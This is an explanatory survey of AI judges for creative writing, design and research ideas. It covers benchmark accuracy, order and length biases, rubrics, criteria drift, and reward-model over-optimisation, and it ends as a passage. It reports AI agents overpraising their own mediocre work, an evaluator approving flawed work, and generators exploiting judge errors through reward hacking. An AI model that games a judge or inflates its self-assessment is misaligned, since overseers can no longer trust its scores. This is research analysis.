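In Fein and colleagues' test, a judge must choose between two stories, so it cannot give both full marks. The test has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from WritingPrompts, and the story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Upvotes also depend on things other than quality, so the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals. They required the winner to be the more recent story, so that it could not have won just by being online longer. Winners were also longer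 than losers in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common.

The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. Small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. The best reward models, which Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, reached 78%.

AI judges score much lower on WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, where 14 off-the-shelf judges averaged 53.9%. Trained annotators rated each text for creative quality from 0 to 3. The dataset includes only pairs for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

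| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories by Reddit users | Eight genres, all by AI models |
| Who picks the winner | Forum voters | Trained annotators |
| Texts with errors | Kept | Screened out |
| Length | Longer and shorter winners balanced | Pairs with large differences removed |
| Best off-the-shelf judge | 73% | 68.7% (English) |
| Best reward model | 78% | 81.8% (English) |

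The gap may be partly because model judges are good at spotting mistakes and WritingPreferenceBench contains few. But when Fein and colleagues read 50 of their own story pairs, they found that bad grammar and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losing stories. The losers were more often dry or confusing, while many winners had a twist or a good joke.

Genre explains little, since the 14 judges averaged 53% on the English fiction in WritingPreferenceBench, about the same as on everything else. Two other differences seem more important. Many voters produce a more stable verdict than three annotators do, and two AI-written texts that have both passed a check for errors are probably more alike than two stories by different Reddit users.

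Accuracy also varies widely between genres, which averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the annotators' favourite for 80% of the English poems but only 35% of the English scripts. On those scripts, 13 of the 14 judges did worse than chance, which suggests that they shared a preference the annotators didn't have. However, the percentages imply that there were only about 23 pairs of scripts, so a few unusual pairs could explain the result.

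Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, in English and Chinese. Scores ranged from 51% to 64%, and adding written criteria to the prompt made little difference for most of the judges. GPT-5.2 scored 53%. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025, scored highest, although differences of a few points mean little with so few pairs. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what the best current judges can do.

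Results are similar in advertising. For *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 blind comparisons of ideas that 16 models had written for 100 brands. AI judges' rankings of the 16 models correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' ranking. But the professionals' ranking was itself close, with the top model expected to beat the bottom one only 61% of the time. American participants favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among Australian and British participants. When models are this close, two panels of people might also rank them differently.

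### Order, length and familiar prose

Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position twice. A judge that does this is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half right. It is therefore possible to work out how often each judge was right when it did not contradict itself:

accuracy when consistent = (overall accuracy − ½ × share of contradictions) / (1 − share of contradictions)

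| Judge | Overall accuracy | Contradictions | Accuracy when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have similar overall scores for different reasons. Kimi-K2.6 almost always makes the same choice when the order of a pair is swapped, but its choices are not much better than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually chooses based on position, but it was right 72% of the time on the roughly 100 pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders. Averaging over both orders would hide this difference, but a developer who kept only DeepSeek-V4-Flash's consistent verdicts would have a smaller, more accurate set.

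Length is harder to correct for, because people may also prefer longer pieces. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model without balancing the lengths, it learned a real pattern in the votes but applied it too broadly, choosing the longer story in most cases. Its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%, despite far more training data. Controls for length can also be loose. In the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, the lengths of the winning texts vary three times as much as those of the losing ones.

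Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Earlier studies summarised by Nik Khah and Bahreini found that models prefer their own writing and that of related models. One of these studies attributed the preference to predictability, because judges gave higher scores than people did to text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Llama's scores for the 200 stories fit this pattern. It tended to give higher ratings to stories it found more predictable, even for novelty and surprise.

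If so, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant might make things worse, since it makes a model's writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. Every copy wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. After training, the stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% less for Zephyr. But when the judges were asked which story was better, the researchers' best estimate was that training increased no judge's preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about five points on the most different pairs.

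Training made the judges more sensitive to length and order, and made asking them which of two texts was "more creative" useless. As a basic check, the researchers paired each story with the same words in random order. No trained judge reliably chose the real story as "more creative", and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. They all passed when asked which was "better". Larger models may not make this mistake, but the check is easy to run, and a judge that fails it is not measuring creativity in any useful sense.

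### What judges notice and what they reward

Two judges may disagree because they notice different qualities or because they weigh the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using 21 model judges and 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers. For every pair, each judge chose the better answer and marked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, insight or correctness.

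Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges that chose mostly by position, as well as comparisons on which a judge contradicted itself. For one pair of home-workout plans, 8 judges preferred one plan and 11 preferred the other. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found plan A more insightful. The designers who disagreed about phone screens also often agreed on the screens' attributes.

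Agreement was high on average but lower on some criteria. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 92% of the time but on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, so some of their disagreement is about facts.

To find out what each judge rewards, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts its choices from its attribute comparisons:

P(A preferred) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

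Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge appears to give that attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Google's Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness, while its successor, Gemma 4 31B, weighted following instructions above correctness. The formula describes a judge's behaviour, but the model may not make its choices this way.

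Collections of labelled pairs also differ in which answers they count as better. Wordier answers tended to win in one collection labelled by AI and lose in another whose labels came from a benchmark. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to the labels in each collection, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With only 256 labelled examples from each collection, this worked better than retraining the model for all four judges they tested. The data are mostly ordinary chatbot answers, so the gain might be smaller for fiction. Still, some of an off-the-shelf judge's apparent bad taste may come from weighting attributes in a way that a few hundred labels can correct.

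### Whether a model can learn taste

Trained reward models are good evidence that creative preferences are consistent enough to predict, despite the low scores of off-the-shelf judges. One trained model matches 78% of the verdicts in LitBench, so those verdicts must contain a pattern that the off-the-shelf judges miss.

The 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench is the score of a single reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It would be even stronger evidence, because nobody had trained that model on the benchmark, but two others of the same kind scored 57% and 63% in English. Those scores undermine the claim in *Beyond Correctness* that reasoning before the verdict makes the difference. The results also list the same English average, and identical scores in seven of the eight genres, for two unrelated reward models. This looks like a copying error and is a reason to treat the other figures with some caution.

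Other evidence suggests that written reasoning can lower a judge's accuracy. A reward model that Fein and colleagues trained to reason before choosing was 72% accurate, compared with 78% without reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *EnGRICH* that this may happen because a judge with only two possible verdicts can easily be right for bad reasons, and training that rewards only the verdict reinforces those reasons.

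Their solution uses 12,000 comparisons with human-written critiques. A second model learns from these critiques which points a good critique of a given pair should cover. The judge earns extra reward for covering those points correctly, but only if its verdict is also right. The method then extends to 48,000 comparisons without critiques. It beat the other training methods they tried on all seven tests, including LitBench.

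*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to teach models taste, in this case for research ideas. It reduced recent articles from management journals to short pitches that gave the research question and theory but no methods or results. The task was to say which of four tiers of journal, from "exceptional" to "limited", had published each article. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

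| Who sorted the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on 4,479 earlier pitches and their tiers | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members (ties left out) | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading off-the-shelf models | 31.1% |

The trained model was Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. In seven other social sciences, the best trained models scored from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

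Part of the gap comes from poor placement of the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, much as Llama gave nearly every story a 5. When comparing two pitches from different tiers, GPT-5.2 picked the higher one 79% of the time without special training, and a trained GPT-4.1 did so 84% of the time. Off-the-shelf models can therefore identify the ideas top journals prefer better than their 31% suggests. The experts also had trouble with exact tiers, on which they hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.05), but they agreed moderately on the order (an alpha of 0.31).

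It is also unclear whether the trained models learned to recognise good ideas or only which topics and phrases are typical of top journals. Gong and colleagues argue that if such surface cues were enough, models without the training would do better than chance. But an untrained model might pick up the same cues without being able to link them to the right tier. When the researchers shortened the pitches further, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55% to 49%, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33%. The small model seems to have relied heavily on wording, much more than the large one did.

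The labels record where a finished article appeared. Editors also considered its methods and results, which the pitches leave out. Every article in the test had been accepted somewhere, so the labels do not cover ideas that no journal would publish. They also do not record whether an idea turned out to be true or useful. The trained model outperformed the experts only at predicting journals, after training on thousands of examples that the experts did not study. Upvotes have a similar limitation, since they record what readers of one forum enjoyed.

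Standards in a field also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of the recent management pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles, and it rated about 50% more pitches "exceptional" than it should have. Retraining would keep the model up to date with what journals accept, but if a field comes to overvalue a certain kind of work, the model will learn to overvalue it too.

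## Turning taste into written criteria

A reward model learns its standards from thousands of past choices, and a developer cannot easily read those standards or change one of them. Written criteria are easier to inspect. They replace the question of whether a landing page is good with narrower ones, such as whether its colours and type belong together and whether a customer can find the booking button. Many tests of AI models now include a list of grading criteria, called a rubric. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, and PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, whose criteria the papers' authors helped write.

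### From one question to a score

A developer starts by choosing the criteria and describing what weak, average and excellent work looks like on each. The developer then attaches examples that a person has scored, because a word like "excellent" means little without them. After deciding how much each criterion counts, the developer compares the judge's scores with a person's verdicts on other work.

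Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, a tool for writing and applying rubrics, combine the scores in the usual way, with a weighted sum:

overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / L

Each s is a text's level on one criterion, from 1 to L, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 100. In the paper's example, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a text reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, so its score is (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) / 5 = 56. The lowest possible score is 20, so 56 is slightly below the middle of the scale.

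For the final comparison, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen. GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions to a model judge. The developer edits the criteria and marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks. It uses two measures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they also reject. One number combines them:

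alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

The researchers tried this on 100 AI-written product descriptions, 49 of which they had judged to be bad. With four criteria they chose themselves, the checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also rejected 39% of the good ones, for an alignment score of 66%. An earlier tool that chose its own criteria used nine checks and caught only 49% of the bad descriptions while rejecting the same share of good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs. Choosing the criteria by hand therefore helped with the product descriptions but not the call summaries, and neither tool came close to replacing a human evaluator.

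Criteria also make no difference if the judge ignores them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been reasonable, because Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote the reversed criteria, may have made mistakes, and because an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives the wrong dose". But these problems seem unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts. Judges ignoring criteria may also help explain why written criteria made little difference to most of the judges that Chen and colleagues tested on creative writing.

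### Anthropic's design evaluator

At Anthropic, an engineer used written criteria to make Claude's web pages less generic. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a system of two AI agents, a generator that builds a page and an evaluator that grades it. Both receive the same four criteria:

- Design quality: whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
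- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices, or only templates, default components and familiar AI patterns such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: whether spacing, contrast, colour harmony and the hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- Functionality: whether people can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, but its designs were often bland. Rajasekaran therefore gave more weight to design quality and originality, to push the generator to take risks.

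Weights like these can change which design wins. Suppose the evaluator gave the two bicycle shop pages the following scores out of 5:

| | Page A (plain, white) | Page B (dark photograph) |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | 3 | 4 |
| Originality | 2 | 4 |
| Craft | 5 | 4 |
| Functionality | 5 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 75 | 70 |
| Total with weights of 35, 35, 15 and 15 | 65 | 74 |

Choosing between the two sets of weights is a judgement about what the page is for, and a shop owner who mainly wants bookings might reject the second set. A weighted sum also lets a striking photograph make up for a button that customers can't find. When Rajasekaran adapted the method to whole applications, each criterion had a minimum score, and work that fell below any minimum failed. With a minimum of 3 for functionality, page B would fail under either set of weights.

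To calibrate the evaluator, Rajasekaran put scored examples in its prompt, with a breakdown of each score. This brought its judgement closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and made its scores drift less from round to round. The evaluator could also use a web browser to move around the live page and take screenshots before scoring each criterion and writing a critique. A single screenshot would not show what happens when someone presses the booking button.

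The generator then used the critique to refine its design or start again in a different style. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours. For a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished, dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran had expected. The generator discarded that page in the tenth round and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries.

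Anthropic reports that AI agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, so it used a separate agent as the evaluator. The separate evaluator was still lenient, because it too was a language model inclined to be generous to AI output, but making it sceptical was easier than making the generator criticise its own work. In the later work on applications, the evaluator found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. Rajasekaran had to repeatedly read its logs, find verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions.

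The wording of the criteria also influenced the designs in unexpected ways. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed them towards one look. Scores generally rose over the rounds before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. This was an early sign that scores can rise without people seeing an improvement.

It is hard to tell how much the evaluator contributed, because part of the benefit came from using the criteria as instructions. Even the first version of a page, made before any feedback, was noticeably better than what Claude produced without them. There was also no blind comparison, and one person wrote the criteria, scored the examples and judged the results. The account therefore shows that a developer can bring an evaluator closer to one person's taste, but not that anyone else would prefer the pages.

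### Where the points come from

A total score can hide which criteria decided the result. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays, and four AI models, including GPT-4o, wrote the other 24. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' essays 53.44.

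Since the total is a sum, the gap of 18.35 points can be divided exactly among the criteria:

| Criterion | AI average minus student average |
|---|---|
| Spelling and related norms | +4.72 |
| Register (formality suited to the genre) | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria together | +8.53 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |
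| Creativity of expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creativity of content | −3.06 |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the gap. The AI essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70 of them. The rubric gave half of its points to expression, while the national framework it was partly based on gives expression 10 points out of 45.

The students had the highest average for creativity of content and for natural phrasing, and tied with one of the models for creativity of expression. But the readers hardly agreed on these three criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between single readers was 0.09 to 0.19 for the three, compared with 0.61 for the total. Anyone writing a rubric therefore has to choose between giving points for spelling, which makes the scores more consistent, and giving points for creativity,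 which brings back the disagreement that the rubric was meant to reduce.

The weights explain only part of the gap. Without spelling and register, the AI essays would still lead by about 10 points, and the two creativity criteria would need almost six times their weight to cancel the AI lead on everything else. The students' ages also matter, because the gap was 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high-school level, though there were only two student essays at each level. The readers had also studied labelled AI and student essays before they helped write the rubric, and they guessed the source of each essay as they scored it. If they associated AI with unoriginal writing, they could have given the AI essays lower marks for creativity.

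### Learning the criteria from expert writing

Researchers can also derive criteria from work they already consider good. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section at a time from well-regarded computer science papers and had AI models write replacements of similar length. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared each replacement with the original and chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped create, the replacement scored higher every time.

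The researchers searched for rubrics that reverse this result. The search starts with a prompt that tells a model how to write a rubric for a given paper. A judge uses the rubric to score the original section and the AI replacement, and the difference between the scores measures how well the prompt works. Another model receives the prompt, the score difference and the examples where the AI version won, and proposes a better prompt. The researchers instruct this model to propose changes that reflect real quality instead of superficial signs of human authorship. They also limit the prompt's length so the model cannot keep adding requirements. After several rounds, they keep the best prompt.

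In a first trial with 13 papers, the average score on papers held back for validation rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the AI sections. The early rubrics listed each paper's specific claims and results, which favoured sections that tried to summarise the whole paper. The later rubrics gave credit for concision and for leaving out material that belonged elsewhere.

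The method assumes that the expert's version is better, so its rubrics could reward signs of human authorship. Li and colleagues checked this by applying the rubrics to papers of different quality. Human authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on high-quality papers, 0.95 on medium ones and 0.37 on weak ones. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have produced a similar gap in all three groups.

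The judge also matters, because a good rubric is evidently not enough if the judge can't recognise the described qualities in the text. Even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest of the four judges tested, scored AI writing above the human originals on stories and Wikipedia articles. The other three favoured the human originals on both, and all four did on sections of academic papers.

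The researchers also used the rubrics as a reward to train Qwen3.5-27B to write. A larger model applied the rubrics during training and GPT-5.6 applied them in the final test. In these results, the human original always counts as 10:

| | Before training | After training | Best other AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

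The researchers also preferred the trained model to the untrained one in blind comparisons, by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories. These tests were small, with the researchers as the judges, and did not compare the trained model with the human originals or a stronger AI model. The scores in the table may favour the trained model because it was trained on the same kind of rubric.

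The rubrics also missed things that a simple program could measure. In the stories, the trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the originals. When the researchers added a program that rewarded writing that resembled the originals in features such as sentence length and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

Experts' comments on drafts are another possible source of criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly revises a rubric to reflect such comments. The revised rubrics covered more of the criteria in a reference rubric, but in some fields they also included more criteria that did not belong. Overall agreement with the reference, as measured by a model judge, improved in four of six fields.

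### Sibley's argument that no list is sufficient

Better criteria might bring a model judge closer to expert opinion without ever capturing it completely. The philosopher Frank Sibley gave a reason to expect this in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), which distinguishes two kinds of remark about works of art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice that a page has a dark photograph and large letters, but it takes taste to notice that the page is graceful, delicate or garish.

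According to Sibley, a quality like gracefulness always depends on features like colour and spacing. If the designer changes the colours or the spacing, the page may stop being graceful. But no set of such features guarantees that a page is graceful. Someone who is told that a shape has four equal sides and four right angles can work out that it is a square without seeing it, but nobody can work out in the same way that a page is graceful, however long the description.

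Features can sometimes rule a quality out, since a page entirely in pale grey can hardly be garish. Sibley claims that they can never guarantee that a quality is present. Even a description that also ruled out everything that usually spoils gracefulness would not prove that the page was graceful. One reason to believe this is that the same feature can have opposite effects, depending on what surrounds it. The dark photograph might make one shop's page dramatic and another's gloomy.

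*Aesthetic Appraisal* argues that Sibley's talk of negative conditions is misleading, but defends his main claim. It notes that people often define aesthetic words using other aesthetic words, so a definition need not lead back to non-aesthetic features. Anthropic's criteria likewise explain design quality in terms of coherence and mood, which also take taste to recognise. The evaluator still has to make judgements of taste, but makes several smaller ones instead of a single overall one.

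Sibley's argument does not seem to show that automatic judges must fail. It concerns what follows logically from a description, whereas an evaluator only has to be right often enough to be useful. Features that never prove that a story is good may still make it likely, which is how a trained reward model can match 78% of readers' verdicts on LitBench.

But likelihoods hold only for work similar to the examples they came from. Purple gradients are a fair sign of a generic page as long as generators use them by default. Once a generator has instructions to avoid them, their absence is weak evidence of originality. If Sibley is right, a developer can keep replacing such signs but will never find a set that works for every design.

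A result can also meet the criteria without being liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains that, for Kant, a judgement of taste rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. On that view, the shop owner could accept every score in the rubric and still not like the page, so it makes sense to ask for an overall verdict as well as the separate scores.

### One meaning for a contested word

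Even a sensible criterion can have several meanings. An "original" page for a repair shop might be unlike other shops' pages, unlike what AI usually produces, or full of deliberate choices, even if each is familiar. If the prompt doesn't define "original", the judge has to choose a meaning, and readers can't tell from the score which one it chose.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that ambiguity collapse is a general risk when models apply rubrics. It occurs when a word has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to settle its meaning. One of the paper's examples is an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which different political traditions understand differently.

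Defining the terms helps only in part, because a word with one clear definition can still be vague. Rajasekaran's criteria define originality as evidence of custom decisions, which removes much of the ambiguity. But they don't specify how many custom decisions are enough, or whether a standard layout with an unusual photograph qualifies. In such borderline cases, the score still depends on the model's judgment, even though it appears to follow from the rubric.

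Human graders also choose meanings without saying so. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that some choice is often necessary, but they see three differences when a model makes it: one model can apply its interpretation to an enormous number of cases, people are more likely to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable person to appeal to. They add that agreement among several models would not remove the problem, since the models might all have adopted the same meaning. Two designers who understand "original" differently will probably disagree over some page and find out why, but with a single judge that always uses the same meaning, there is no disagreement to reveal the choice.

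The argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often a hidden choice of meaning changes a verdict, but one of the proposed remedies could help measure this. The judge applies several rewordings of the same rule to each case, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to a person. The disagreement also shows which rule needs clarifying. Another suggestion is to ask which past example a new case more closely resembles, instead of whether it fits a definition. Scored examples, like those in the prompt of Anthropic's evaluator, already allow some of this comparison.

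### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues found that people's criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They watched nine people with experience of building AI applications use EvalGen to grade a model that picked out up to three well-known people, places or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described them. Their finding contradicts the method so far, which assumes that people know their criteria before they start.

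Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant had a rule against hashtags but was no longer sure what it should forbid after seeing outputs that turned "#Nike" into "Nike". The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

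This creates a circular problem, because people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. Drift also makes the grades less reliable as a standard for judges. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

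Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the behaviour of a particular model. A new model or a revised prompt would produce new kinds of output and could start the process again. This happened with a fairly factual task, and if people cannot say in advance what counts as a correctly extracted name, they are unlikely to do better at defining a satisfying ending.

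Later studies found similar results, although none has followed people long enough to show whether their criteria eventually stop changing. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, observed 12 practitioners scoring essays, CVs, products or simulated patients with an AI model's help. These practitioners also discovered criteria as they looked at the results, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" This study shares a researcher with the earlier one, so the two are not fully independent. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports something similar without human graders. Its method adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, and the lists grew as new faults appeared. One added criterion penalized needless detail.

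Drift is not always an improvement. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) asked people to assess chatbot answers against set criteria over successive rounds. The evaluators became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They confused one criterion with another, and some took a large number of references as a sign of credibility without checking that the references were genuine. A criterion may therefore change because evaluators understand the work better, or because they have come to rely on whatever is easiest to notice.

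One response is to reverse the usual order and score the work before writing the criteria. Attune, a system built by Chopra and colleagues, compares the items with one another and assigns scores, then derives criteria from the results for the user to correct. A simpler option is to try the criteria on old work. For *Exposía* (2026), a collection of student research proposals and feedback, university teachers tested 36 grading criteria on proposals from earlier students and reworded them before the course began. Such a test can reveal unclear wording, but not faults that appear only in the new work.

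The two EvalGen users who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria were glad they had, and another user said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. For the shop's landing page, the owner would look through a batch of designs and say what is wrong with them before anyone writes the rubric. When the owner revises a criterion after seeing a later design, the designs already graded under the old version need to be checked again, just as teachers sometimes regrade the first essays in a pile after reading the rest.

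## What happens when output is optimised against an automatic judge

A developer can use a judge's score as a measure of finished work or as a target for new work. The simplest way to use it as a target is best-of-n sampling, in which a generator writes n stories and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a batch of stories, training makes it more likely to write ones like those that scored highly, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. A story can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so both methods also select for stories the judge overrates.

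### How selection favours a judge's errors

Suppose that a judge's score for a story is the story's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real:

share of the gain that is quality = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = ½

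The best-scoring of 10 stories will score about 2.2 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.1 points above average. For the best-scoring of 100, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. A perfect judge would pick a story 2.5 points better than average from the same 100.

Such a judge would choose the better of two random stories 75% of the time. That is close to the best reward models on LitBench, which agree with readers 78% of the time. Its scores would exaggerate every improvement, but the improvements would be real, and more selection would always help.

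Systematic biases do more damage than random error. If the judge also rewards length, and length is unrelated to quality, the bias at first acts like another random error. With a variance of 1, it would reduce the share of the gain that is real from a half to a third. Averaging several scores for each story would reduce the random error but not the bias.

The harm is greater if length improves a story up to a point. Suppose the judge learned from stories that were at most 50 words longer than usual, among which longer ones were better, and it now gives 2 points for every extra 100 words:

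| Extra words | Judge's credit | Actual change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| 100 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| 200 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| 400 | +8.0 | 0 |
| 600 | +12.0 | −6.0 |

The judge scores the stories it was trained on almost correctly but makes large errors on the longest ones. Best-of-n sampling would rarely produce those because the generator seldom writes them, but reinforcement learning can train the generator to write only stories of that length. Gao and colleagues use length as an example of this problem, and had seen trained models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

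### The shape of the curve

Researchers had often noticed such over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. Tracking people's opinions throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

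The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas describe the gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones. The constant α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The researchers fitted the first formula on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

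According to the formulas, the whole improvement is lost at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the distance grows very slowly as more answers are sampled. If quality peaked at the best of 100 answers, the whole gain would be lost only at the best of about five million. Reinforcement learning does not slow the distance in this way, because each round starts from the model that the last round changed.

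Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models performed little better than chance. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it leaves out the error that arises when human labels differ from what people want, for instance when raters choose an answer that only looks right.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

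### Stories about the galaxy

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in creative writing. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, to write stories that would score highly with a LitBench reward model trained on Reddit users' votes. They used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a test scored by a model, as an outside check.

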